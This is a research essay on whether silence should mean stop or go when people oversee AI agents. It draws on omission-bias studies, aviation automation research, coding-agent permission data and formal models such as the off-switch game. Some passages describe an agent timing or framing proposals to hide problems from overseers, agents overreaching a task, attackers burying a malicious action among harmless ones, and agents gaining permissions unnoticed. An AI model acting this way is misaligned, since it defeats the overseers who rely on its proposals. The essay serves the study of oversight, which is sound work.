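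*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis of 21 samples from 13 articles, put the average effect at 0.45 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval was 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be small or fairly large. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. It was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions.

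The meta-analysis also found some indication, from too few studies to be sure, that the size of the effect depends on the person's role. John is under no obligation to look after Lendl's diet, but Ana's job as an overseer includes stopping bad plans. Spranca and colleagues suspected that people might even prefer action to inaction when they expect someone to act. If so, people would excuse Ana's silence less readily than John's.

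### Not objecting to a change

In most everyday cases, doing nothing also leaves things as they are, so it is hard to tell whether people favour inaction or the status quo. A default-proceed design separates the two, because the pump starts if Ana does nothing. *Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) separated them with stories about four investors, each of whom would have been $1,200 better off had he chosen differently. Twenty students ranked the four investors by how bad each would feel.

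| Investor | What he did | Did his shares change? | Average rank (1 = feels worst, 4 = feels best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | considered switching and decided against it | no | 3.35 |
| Frank | did not object when his manager proposed switching | yes | 2.20 |
| George | switched | yes | 2.05 |
| Henry | objected when his manager proposed switching | no | 1.40 |

The students read five sets of stories like this, including one about a passenger who doesn't object to changing flights and is injured when the plane crashes. In most of the sets, 14 of the 20 students thought that the person who objected and kept things as they were would feel worse than the person who let the change happen, and 4 thought the opposite. So people seem to associate regret with acting rather than with changing something.

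Frank is the closest of the four to an overseer who stays silent, and the students expected him to feel almost as bad as George, who made the switch himself. Their average ranks across all five sets were 2.13 and 1.99, and Ritov and Baron report no test of that small difference. They suggest that when someone else proposes a change at a particular moment, it is easy to imagine having given the other answer. An overseer always gets such a proposal, so her silence may not feel like ordinary inaction to her. But the students were predicting how people would feel about their own losses, and their judgments of someone who let a neighbour's workshop flood might be quite different.

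The same paper tested how people respond when a change will happen unless they object. Ritov and Baron had 25 students choose between pairs of options, such as two student loans or two insurance policies. They later told the students that one option was in place and that the other would replace it unless they objected. Students let the change through 27% of the time when it replaced the option they had preferred, and objected only 10% of the time when it brought in the one they had preferred.

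So even an overseer who has read the message may let through a plan she would not have chosen. The students' preferences were probably weak, however, because the researchers had used their earlier answers to make the options about equally attractive. Most people would have a stronger preference about whether to flood a workshop. Laziness cannot explain the result, since the students had to press the space bar to let the change through.

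In a further experiment, 50 students made choices of this kind in nine versions, which varied which option was the status quo and which required action. When a student's choice changed with the option that required action, it moved towards inaction 72% of the time. When it changed with the status quo, it moved towards the status quo 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. Students favoured the status quo, at 62%, only when both options required action. This suggests that a pump system with two buttons and no default might make engineers slightly more likely to leave the water where it is.

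*Reference points and omission bias*, a later paper by Baron and Ritov, varied the status quo separately from the choice between acting and not acting. When the outcome was the worse one, people always judged acts more harshly than omissions. When it was the better one, this difference shrank or reversed. So an overseer who approves a plan that turns out well may get at least as much credit as one who lets it through without objecting, even though she would get more blame if it went badly.

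### Letting the timer run out

The experiment most like a veto window comes from DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), *The omission strategy*. One player owned a dollar, and another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the time ran out, a computer program took the whole dollar, gave the taker 85 cents and left the owner with nothing. Letting the time run out was worse for both players than taking 90 cents openly. In one version, a third player could then fine the taker up to 30 cents. The researchers recruited 225 people online for the first experiment and 186 for the second, in which takers could also split the dollar evenly.

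| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Takers who let the time run out, no fines | 28% | 21% |
| Takers who let the time run out, fines possible | 51% | 49% |
| Average fine for taking 90 cents openly | 21 cents | 24 cents |
| Average fine for letting the time run out | 14 cents | 16 cents |

The threat of a fine roughly doubled the share of takers who let the time run out, and the third players fined those takers less. In follow-up experiments, takers could get the same 85 cents only by choosing it, and the third players then fined that choice more than taking 90 cents. In the first of these experiments, the fines were about 30 cents for choosing the 85 cents and 19 cents for taking 90. So the third players had fined takers less because they let the time run out, not because of the outcome.

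The owners rated letting the time run out and taking 90 cents openly as about equally wrong, whereas the third players thought the open choice was clearly worse. If people react to a flood in the same way, Ana's neighbour won't care much whether she tapped a button, but her manager and a jury will.

The threat of a fine didn't make the takers fairer. When fines were possible, the share who took only 10 cents fell from 8% to 3% in the first experiment, and the share who split the dollar evenly fell from 32% to 17% in the second. The researchers tested only the rise in time-outs, so these drops may be partly noise. But a company that disciplines engineers for approving harmful plans, and not for letting them through, should expect some of them to stop tapping "approve" without vetoing more often.

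The stakes were tiny, and 15 seconds is so short that some takers may have been slow. A third player couldn't tell which takers had let the time run out on purpose, and this may partly explain the lower fines. *The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011) tests whether people go easier on omissions because omissions leave little evidence of a choice. In its experiments, some characters could have rescued a victim but "opted out" by pressing a button that clearly had no effect on the victim. People judged them as harshly as characters who killed the victim directly.

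Suppose the pump system has a "no objection" button that clears the message from Ana's screen but does not affect when the pump starts. If she presses it, people will probably judge her much as they would if she had approved the pumping. A record that she opened the message at 16:31 would be weaker evidence, because it shows that she knew about the plan but not that she had made up her mind. So a company's screen design may affect how harshly others judge its engineers, even if the engineers want the same things and the pump does the same thing.

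### When people say "she flooded it"

Cushman and Young (2011) propose that whether someone acted affects moral judgement by changing how much people see them as a cause. If one person rolls a ball at some bowling pins and another watches a rolling ball go by without stopping it, people may think the first did more to cause the pins to fall. They suggest that when the result is bad, people blame the first person more for this reason, and not because they follow a separate moral rule about acts and omissions. The students in the tennis experiment fit this proposal fairly well. Most of those who judged John less harshly when he stayed silent also said that he had played a smaller part in causing Lendl's illness, and gave that as a good reason for their judgement.

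Moral judgements can also affect whether people see behaviour as doing or allowing. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*, report two experiments in which people were more likely to describe behaviour as doing, and less likely to describe it as allowing, if they thought it morally bad. The later paper *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* groups this with findings that moral judgements also influence whether people think someone acted freely, acted intentionally or caused a result.

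If this holds for overseers, two people who agree on every fact about Ana's silence might still describe it differently. Someone who thinks she let a workshop flood to save garden furniture might say she flooded it, while someone who knows the stores held urgently needed medicine might say she let the water in. An investigator who writes that the engineer "allowed" the flood may therefore have already judged her leniently before discussing blame.

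### The nurse and the triage system

*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised paper for the 2026 ESPP conference on philosophy and psychology, reports two online experiments about an AI system that decides how urgently hospital patients need care. The system wrongly classes a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions of the story. In the "in the loop" version, a person must authorise the system's decisions, as under an opt-in design. In the "on the loop" version, people step in only when necessary, which is close to a default-proceed design. In the "out of the loop" version, people give up control once the system is running.

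Participants rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. Ratings of the nurse were very similar whether she was in the loop or on the loop. Both differed from her ratings when she was out of the loop by more than 1.39 standard deviations, about three times the average omission effect in the meta-analysis. Presumably people held her much less responsible when she could no longer intervene. Ratings of the AI system were effectively the same in all three versions.

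It seems to matter whether the nurse could intervene, but not whether she had to approve. This is some evidence that people judge an overseer's silence no less harshly than her approval. With about 87 people in each group, by a rough calculation, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. It would have missed a difference of 0.3 about half the time, so it may have missed a modest omission effect.

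The nurse is also unlike Ana in A and B1, because nothing suggests that she wanted the patient to wait. Whether she authorised the system's decision or didn't step in, she failed to notice a mistake. People may treat those two failures alike and still distinguish between approving a flood the overseer wants and saying nothing about it.

In the second experiment, with 520 people, the system either met or failed to meet two conditions that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set for meaningful human control. The system must reliably respond to the reasons that people would consider morally decisive, and its behaviour must trace back to at least one person who understands it. When the system failed to meet these conditions, people held the IT staff and the board slightly more responsible, but they did not hold the nurse detectably less responsible. The conditions explained only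 about 2% to 3% of the variation in the ratings of the IT staff and the board. This pattern is what Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would lead us to expect.

### One button to press

An overseer's own sense of responsibility may not match how others judge her. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. When the drone got into trouble, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI greyed out unsafe actions, leaving some people six choices and others four, two or one. On the last flight every action led to a crash, so everyone had at least one failure to think about.

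People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. But they made better and faster decisions, because the one action left on the screen was the right one.

People rarely rejected every action. It happened 22 times in about 700 decisions in the group with one action, and between 6 and 11 times in the other groups. Rejecting everything couldn't have saved the drone, and Faas and colleagues call it a pseudo-choice. Ana's veto, by contrast, would keep the workshop dry. Their result may therefore apply more to an overseer whose veto is useless than to one whose veto works.

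The overseer given one action to confirm was working under something like an opt-in design, and tapping the button didn't make her feel responsible. This fits Chiodo and colleagues' claim that someone who can only accept or stop a machine's output is monitoring it trivially. But no drone overseer worked under a design in which silence let an action go ahead, so the experiment can't show whether a silent overseer feels less responsible than one who approves. The answers of the students who thought Frank would feel almost as bad as George hint that the difference may be small.

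Faas and colleagues also asked how responsible the AI and its developer were, and on average people held the two equally responsible. The researchers worry that an overseer who sees the AI as a moral agent may assume its recommendations already take moral considerations into account. Someone in Ana's position might then stay silent because she thinks the system has already considered the neighbour.

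### Is it a mistake to go easier on silence?

Calling the pattern a bias takes a side in the philosophical dispute. Spranca and colleagues do so because they accept, with Bennett and the utilitarian Peter Singer, that acts and omissions are morally equivalent when the intentions, knowledge and results are the same. Students' judgements of their scenarios could not test that assumption. They also allow that people might make better judgements overall by keeping the distinction than by trying to do without it. DeScioli and colleagues prefer the term "omission effect" and think that people who choose omissions are being strategic. But being strategic does not justify a taker who lets the time run out, at the owner's expense, to avoid a bigger fine.

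Spranca and colleagues asked 48 students about an infection that has a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a treatment that prevents this but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In 19 of 144 comparisons, the students rated doing nothing above treatment. When the researchers swapped the two risks, the students preferred treatment, now the riskier option, in only 3 of 144. Even when the students imagined themselves as the patient, on average they leaned towards doing nothing. A patient who takes a bigger risk with his own brain to avoid acting isn't sparing anyone else, so the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing can't justify his choice. At least some of people's preference for inaction therefore seems to be an error, though most of the students didn't make it.

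The explanation based on evidence could also undermine people's intuitions about Ana. If people judge silence less harshly mainly because they usually can't prove that it was deliberate, that would be a good reason for a manager or a court to be careful about punishing her, but not a reason to think she did less wrong. Even the reason for caution disappears once she admits that she wanted the pumping. This needn't worry defenders of the doctrine much, because poisoning a tennis player to win a match has no justification, and Quinn's reply to Rachels already allowed that people can be equally to blame for doing and for allowing an unjustified harm.

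A better test of the doctrine would use cases like Woollard's boulders, in which someone harms one person to save another. Even in such cases, if people call behaviour "doing" partly because they already disapprove of it, their use of the word can't independently support the claim that doing is worse.

People who write rules for overseers have reasons to pay attention to these judgements even if they are mistaken. *In the loop, out of sync* argues that the public may see rules as arbitrary or unfair if they assign responsibility in ways that ordinary people find unintuitive. But the rule-writers would have to decide whose intuitions to follow, since the owners of the dollar disagreed with the third players, and many of the students in 1991 saw no moral difference between acting and staying silent. One of these students thought John was equally immoral whether he recommended the dressing or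 was about to recommend it when Lendl ordered it, but said he had less "blood on his hands" if he kept quiet. On that view, Ana is just as bad in B1 as in A, and whether she flooded the workshop is a separate question.

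## Do overseers catch more errors when silence means stop or when it means go?

A company choosing whether silence should mean stop or go wants to know how many bad proposals will get past its overseers under each default. No experiment seems to compare the two defaults with current AI agents. Researchers have mostly measured how well people check a machine's proposals under one default at a time, first in aviation and lately with coding agents, and most of the measurements come from opt-in designs, where silence means stop.

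### Stopping a plan without catching it

Under an opt-in design, a bad plan can lapse without anyone noticing what is wrong with it. If Ana never opens the request, the workshop stays dry even though she caught nothing. So we need to know how often she reads the proposals, how often she spots the errors in the ones she reads, and how often she approves one without reading it.

Suppose Ana reads half of her proposals and recognises 60% of the bad plans among them. Under the default-proceed design, she stops 30% of all the bad plans. The opt-in design stops those too, along with any unread bad plans she doesn't approve. If she lets every unread request lapse, 80% of the bad plans are stopped, but the good plans she hasn't read lapse too, and one night the company will lose its stores because a good plan lapsed. If she taps "approve" on nine out of ten unread requests to clear her screen, only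 35% of the bad plans are stopped.

More generally, suppose she reads a share *r* of the proposals, spots the problem in a share *s* of the bad ones she reads, and approves a share *a* of the ones she doesn't read. The default-proceed design stops a share *rs* of the bad proposals, and the opt-in design stops *rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*). The second term can't be negative, so opt-in stops at least as many bad proposals if her habits are the same under both designs. Its advantage grows if she sometimes spots a problem and keeps quiet, as in B2, because her silence blocks the proposal under opt-in. A default-proceed design could do better only by changing her habits, for instance if she read the dangerous proposals more carefully because she no longer had to answer the harmless ones.

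### What pilots agreed to

A survey of 206 airline pilots found a strong preference for management by consent, the aviation term for an opt-in design, and the pilots' main reason was that it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception, the opt-out design, when time was short, the workload was high, or the task wasn't critical. The survey measured preferences, not how many errors pilots catch under each design. A pilot who is short of time and overloaded may want fewer questions, but she is also less likely to notice a message that she ought to veto.

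In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well pilots check what they consent to. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others, the aircraft's automation was going to carry it out inappropriately.

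The pilots often didn't notice the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter put this down to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

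*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) notes, for example, that when a pilot enters a new landing runway on some aircraft, the flight computer also deletes the altitude restrictions for the approach. Pilots tend to check only that the system has done what they asked, so they often miss the deletion. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error on it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

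All of Olson and Sarter's pilots worked under management by consent, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have done better or worse under management by exception. The experiment does show that trained professionals can agree to a machine's plan without understanding it.

### Too early or too late

Management by exception has its own difficulties. In the 1990s, aviation planners wanted aircraft to choose their own routes, with air traffic controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, asked four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to solve a problem together using a radar picture of this future airspace. An aircraft had reported that it was starting to climb. Then, close to two crossing streams of traffic, its radio failed and it stopped reporting its altitude.

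One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft, but others said this would be a mad scramble. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have produced more messages than the controllers could handle. Taking over only the nearest few aircraft could have made things worse, because nobody knew what the ones behind them would do. A general warning was of little use because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. One controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything.

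Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify it, slows the traffic and adds to her own workload, while one who waits for clear evidence may have no time left to do anything useful. They doubt that experience solves the problem. After a close call, controllers may step in sooner, but then the trouble they feared never develops, so they can't tell whether they needed to step in and may drift back to waiting.

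Alarms don't remove the dilemma either, in their view, because somebody has to choose the level that sets off the alarm, and the alarm usually goes off too early or too late. This is a problem for an alarm that responds to rising water, but less of one for a flag on any plan that would send water onto someone else's land, because a plan either does that or doesn't.

Dekker and Woods studied a system that didn't exist yet, using six people, a still picture and no time limit, so their work explains why intervening is hard but gives no error rate. The controllers also had to notice the trouble themselves, as Vasquez did in the Uber car, whereas Ana gets a message and has half an hour to respond. A programmer with a thirty-second window is closer to the controllers, because the agent may have started on the plan before she is sure it is bad.

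In *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies*, Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) had pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither operate a simulated unmanned aircraft under management by consent or management by exception. Performance, workload and awareness of the situation did not differ significantly between the two strategies.

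This is roughly what we should expect if everyone is at the controls and paying attention. If Ana reads every proposal, then (1 − *r*) is zero and the two designs stop the same bad plans. But the result doesn't show that the two are equally safe, because an experiment can miss a real difference, and one with volunteers at a simulator is unlikely to test what happens when the overseer is out of the room.

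### Why overseers stop looking

People who study automation have named several ways that human oversight fails. Approval fatigue occurs when people have to approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Automation bias is a tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People also lose situation awareness, which is their perception and understanding of what is going on around the process they are responsible for, as they go from doing the work to watching it.

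Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current AI agents encourage all of these, so that overseeing an agent gradually makes a person worse at it. They build on what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more a system can do by itself, the less practised its operator is when she has to step in. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, many of which concern chatbots or older kinds of automation.

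Approval fatigue makes an overseer approve more of the requests she hasn't read, which reduces the advantage of opt-in. Under a default-proceed design she doesn't have to approve anything, but she may get tired of the messages and stop opening them. Under either design, automation bias makes her less likely to spot the problem in a plan she does read. This bias might be stronger when the message says "I will" instead of "may I", but that is a guess.

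Losing situation awareness also makes Ana worse at spotting bad plans. After a year of letting the system run the pumps, she may have forgotten that the east ditch leads to the workshop. She could then read that the system is going to divert water into that ditch and see nothing wrong. Making her tap "approve" wouldn't help her remember.

### A dangerous command among the harmless ones

The largest measurement with a coding agent comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment, where it asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one of the prompts showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, or 13.6%. (Approving it did nothing, since the vendor had changed only the text on the screen.)

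Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Approval fatigue would explain that drop, but not why testers who had seen few prompts let through five out of six dangerous commands. They may not have been reading the prompts even at the start. They also weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm. Programmers guarding their own files might do better.

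Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with an automatic check called auto mode, so it had an interest in the result. In auto mode, a classifier (an AI model that judges whether an action is too risky) blocks some actions and lets the rest run. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so on these figures, adding a tester's check would have raised the total to 943.

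The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but he points out that auto mode still misses 11%. It did worse on a smaller set of real cases, letting through 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Some of those cases were found because the employee had refused the action, so people working on their own projects do sometimes catch an agent overstepping.

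In auto mode, the user usually hears nothing before an action runs and so has no veto window, which means it isn't a default-proceed design. Anthropic's experiment compares an opt-in design with a machine that takes the overseer's place, and doesn't measure how many testers would have vetoed the same commands during a countdown.

In Anthropic's data from ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. As with Marta's vetoes, this figure alone doesn't show that anyone was careless, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Programmers are likely to have opinions about a plan, and a rejection may only mean that the user wants the work done differently. Still, Devin and Jules can go ahead with a plan if the user doesn't respond. If their users disagree with plans about as often, a timer that runs out while the user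 is away will start a lot of work that she would have rejected.

### People who write their own rules

Asking people in advance what an agent may do seems like a good way to avoid tiring them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were part of the task and 7 went beyond it, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

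One group had to allow or deny every action. For another group, a model decided which actions to ask about. Each person in the last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved, when asked | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions |
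|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 40% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| A model decides when to ask | 54% | 46% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 40% | 67% | 11 | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, only its difference from the group that had to approve each action was statistically reliable. The rule-writing group blocked so few mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved overreaching actions when the assistant asked. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions it carried out, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

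It isn't clear why these people approved more often when asked. Those who had written "never" for a category didn't get prompts about it, so the prompts went to people who were probably already more willing to approve. Yan also points out that the experiment can't separate the effect of writing the rules from the effects of the other differences between the designs.

Some of the approvals weren't mistakes. A person might be glad of travel insurance she didn't ask for, and at least 84% of the people in each group who were asked about a call to the airport approved it. Other approvals are harder to explain that way. Before the day began, participants had said what they would want the assistant to do in various cases. In the rule-writing group, the assistant asked 56 times about an overreaching action to which the participant had earlier said "never", and participants approved 24 of those requests.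 This looks like evidence that people approved actions because the assistant proposed them, though a few may have changed their minds for good reasons.

The middle row of the table is also discouraging, because people approved nearly half of the seven overreaching actions even though the model had flagged all of them. An overseer still has to recognise what is wrong with a flagged proposal. The people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, which is enough time to read a line about a lounge pass but not to review a coding agent's plan.

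### When users switch the questions off

An opt-in design protects people only while they leave it on. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing people's files, including by wiping whole drives and leaking passwords. In 80 reports, one cause was that the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting some call "YOLO mode". In 31, the user did get a prompt, but it showed a command whose effects they could hardly have known. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits anything the script contains.

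These numbers don't show that leaving the prompts on is safer. People write reports when something goes badly wrong, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions ran with and without prompts. The reports show that some users gave up an opt-in design because it prompted them too often.

Anthropic's figures suggest that users often let Claude Code act without asking them first. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent act without approval throughout about 20% of their sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

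The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's steps compared with about 5% for newer users. So they seem to move from approving each action towards watching and stepping in, much like the controllers in Dekker and Woods's future airspace. A user may interrupt because she has caught a mistake, or only because she has thought of something else she wants. The figures don't show how many mistakes users missed between interruptions.

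If the opt-in design annoys a programmer so much that she turns off every prompt, her real choice may have been between a default-proceed design with a veto window and no oversight at all. The formula above doesn't account for this because it assumes she keeps the design she is given. But the figures don't show whether people who switch off approvals would tolerate countdowns, and a stream of countdowns could be just as annoying.

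### Can asking more often make an agent less safe?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a program that scores each of 125 actions for risk and asks a human reviewer about those above a threshold. The others run without her seeing them. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among her first 25 requests. After that, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20% at the sixty-fifth.

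If the program sends the reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If it sends her 64% of the actions, only 42% of the dangerous ones get through. Some dangerous actions then run without review, but she is less tired when she checks the others. If the reviewer can handle 50 requests before she tires, the best share of actions to send her is 72%.

Turan is clear that this result follows from the assumption about how reviewers tire and describes a model, not real people. He also labelled the 125 actions himself and deliberately included many hard cases. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands when fresh, not 100%, which suggests that the assumption is wrong in one respect. If so, a program that asks less often saves attention that would have caught few errors anyway. But a drop from 17% to 5% is still steep, and a real reviewer may tire in something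 like the way the model assumes.

Turan also considers an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the program asks about nearly all of them, an attacker who uses 50 harmless actions has a 40% chance of getting the tired reviewer to approve the malicious one. A default-proceed design would make the attack easier, because the malicious action would go ahead if she simply missed one message among fifty.

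The model doesn't settle the choice between the two defaults, because in it an action that the program doesn't ask about runs without any announcement. Under a default-proceed design, Ana receives every announcement but has to answer only the ones she objects to. If messages she may ignore tire her much less than requests she must answer, this design might leave her fresher for the proposal about the workshop. But there is little reason to think they do if she has to read them all to find that proposal.

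### The experiment that is missing

Recent studies of people overseeing agents have mostly changed what the overseer sees. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a computer, and found that people who reviewed a long record of its steps missed small errors with large effects. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions. Some saw an ordinary prompt, and others also saw how the action connected with the agent's earlier ones. All of them had to answer, so the experiment couldn't show which actions would have gone ahead if they had not responded.

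Yan comes closest to proposing a test of a default-proceed design. He suggests that, for reversible actions, a short countdown could let the agent go ahead while giving the user time to cancel, or to undo the action afterwards. None of his three groups had such a countdown.

A direct comparison wouldn't be hard to set up. Researchers could give two groups of overseers the same agent and the same proposals, including a few bad ones, and change only what happens when nobody answers. They would have to count the good proposals that lapsed as well as the bad ones that ran, since otherwise a design that blocks everything would look perfect.

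It would be harder to let people behave as they do at work. A volunteer who spends twenty minutes only watching an agent will probably answer most of its messages, so the experiment might find no difference, like the one with the unmanned aircraft. To learn what happens in Ana's job, the researchers would have to give people other work, let them leave the room, and run the study for enough weeks that some of them might stop reading the messages.

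## Which AI actions should go ahead on silence?

A company that installs an AI agent has to decide what the agent does when its overseers don't respond to a proposal. Most people who write about this choice think the agent should not go ahead, at least with dangerous actions. Few explicitly defend letting it proceed by default. The arguments for doing so come mainly from people who want agents to work unattended and from people who think approval prompts don't work.

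### Why silence should mean stop

An opt-in design leaves a record of the user's decision. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal AI agents, an agent that wants to use a sensitive tool pauses and stores the tool's name, the details of the proposed action and the reason for it. It then sends the user a request and waits until she answers. If she approves, anyone who investigates later can see what she agreed to. If she stays silent under a default-proceed design, the log records what the AI proposed but not whether she agreed.

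Opt-in also protects people against harm that nobody can undo, such as a flooded workshop. If a good plan lapses by mistake, someone can often still carry it out later. *A2H* (2026), a set of rules for when an agent should contact a human, requires approval for actions with irreversible side effects, such as deleting a database or transferring funds. A late approval can cause trouble too, because a plan that made sense at 16:30 may be a bad one by 18:00. To deal with this, *Faramesh* (2026), a system for controlling what agents do, evaluates the action again after the human approves it.

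If the neighbour asks who decided to flood his workshop, he gets a clearer answer under opt-in. An engineer who taps "approve" without reading hasn't made the decision her own in Susienka's sense, but she did give the order. If Ana was asleep under a default-proceed design, the company can only point to the setting that let the AI go ahead without her reply.

An AI system might take advantage of silence. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing to keep a problem hidden. Under a default-proceed design, it could do this through timing alone, by announcing a bad plan while the overseer slept. Under an opt-in design, it would gain nothing from that timing, though it could still send the request at the end of a long shift.

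Some actions would also weaken human oversight. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in her home folder, because a file there could change the agent's permissions. If such a change went ahead on silence, the user could lose her veto over later plans without noticing.

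### Why silence should mean go

Waiting can also do harm. If Ana is asleep when the water rises, the stores flood under an opt-in design, however good the AI's plan was. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that asking before every file change and command is "a safe default", but that it prevents the user from starting a large task and walking away.

Anthropic later reported that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for others to accept. But Anthropic sells the product, the people who adopted auto mode may differ from those who didn't, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean better code. Auto mode also has no veto window, so the figure is only weak evidence of what a default-proceed design might gain.

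Letting harmless proposals go ahead on silence may also leave an overseer more attention for the dangerous ones, provided she can tell them apart. *A2H* requires approval for irreversible actions, but it also says that agents should contact people as little as possible, to avoid overloading them.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a similar arrangement. At each step, an AI agent either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. If the agent asks while the human is trusting, the action goes ahead, as it would under a default-proceed design. In a simulation on a grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava, and the simulated human learned to oversee it there and trust it elsewhere. The agent finished its task without touching the lava. A second test used more realistic tasks, with a language model playing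 the human. These results suggest that it can be safe for a human to oversee an agent only part of the time if the agent asks at the right moments, but they don't show that a tired engineer will notice when it asks.

### A choice or an oversight?

A critic could say that default-proceed lets an organisation blame someone else for the results of its own choice. The organisation decides that unanswered plans will run, and when one of them floods a workshop, it blames the duty engineer for missing a message. This is close to Elish's worry about moral crumple zones. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but nearly all of it falls on users, who mostly lack the means to do it well.

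The usual reply is that people who are constantly prompted approve requests without really reviewing them. Anthropic had earlier reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and *the human in the loop illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, concludes that many of these approvals aren't meaningful reviews. A company could send an engineer 300 requests a day and then, after a flood, point to the record of her approval. That would be at least as unfair to her as blaming her for a missed message, because the record makes it look as if she agreed.

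The reply shows that opt-in can be a sham too, but an engineer who can't keep up under opt-in can stop answering. Requests then pile up, work stops, and her manager has to act. Under default-proceed, the work continues, so nobody has to notice that she has stopped reading the proposals.

### The off-switch game

Whether opt-in's protection is worth the delay depends on how good the AI's proposals are. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a way to work this out. It models whether a robot would have any reason to let a human switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth zero, and the action is worth *U*, which the human knows and the robot doesn't.

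A rational human stops the action only when *U* is negative. A robot that waits therefore gets the value of the good actions and avoids the bad ones, and on average it never does worse than by acting at once or switching itself off. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

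Rob gains less by asking when he knows her tastes better. If the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth points out that Rob might also misunderstand her answer. If he mistook a yes for a no, or the reverse, 2% of the time, asking would be worth about 39.7, less than booking at once. Silence is much easier to misread than a yes or a no. If the overseer is silent because she is asleep, a default-proceed system treats her silence as a yes and an opt-in system treats it as a no.

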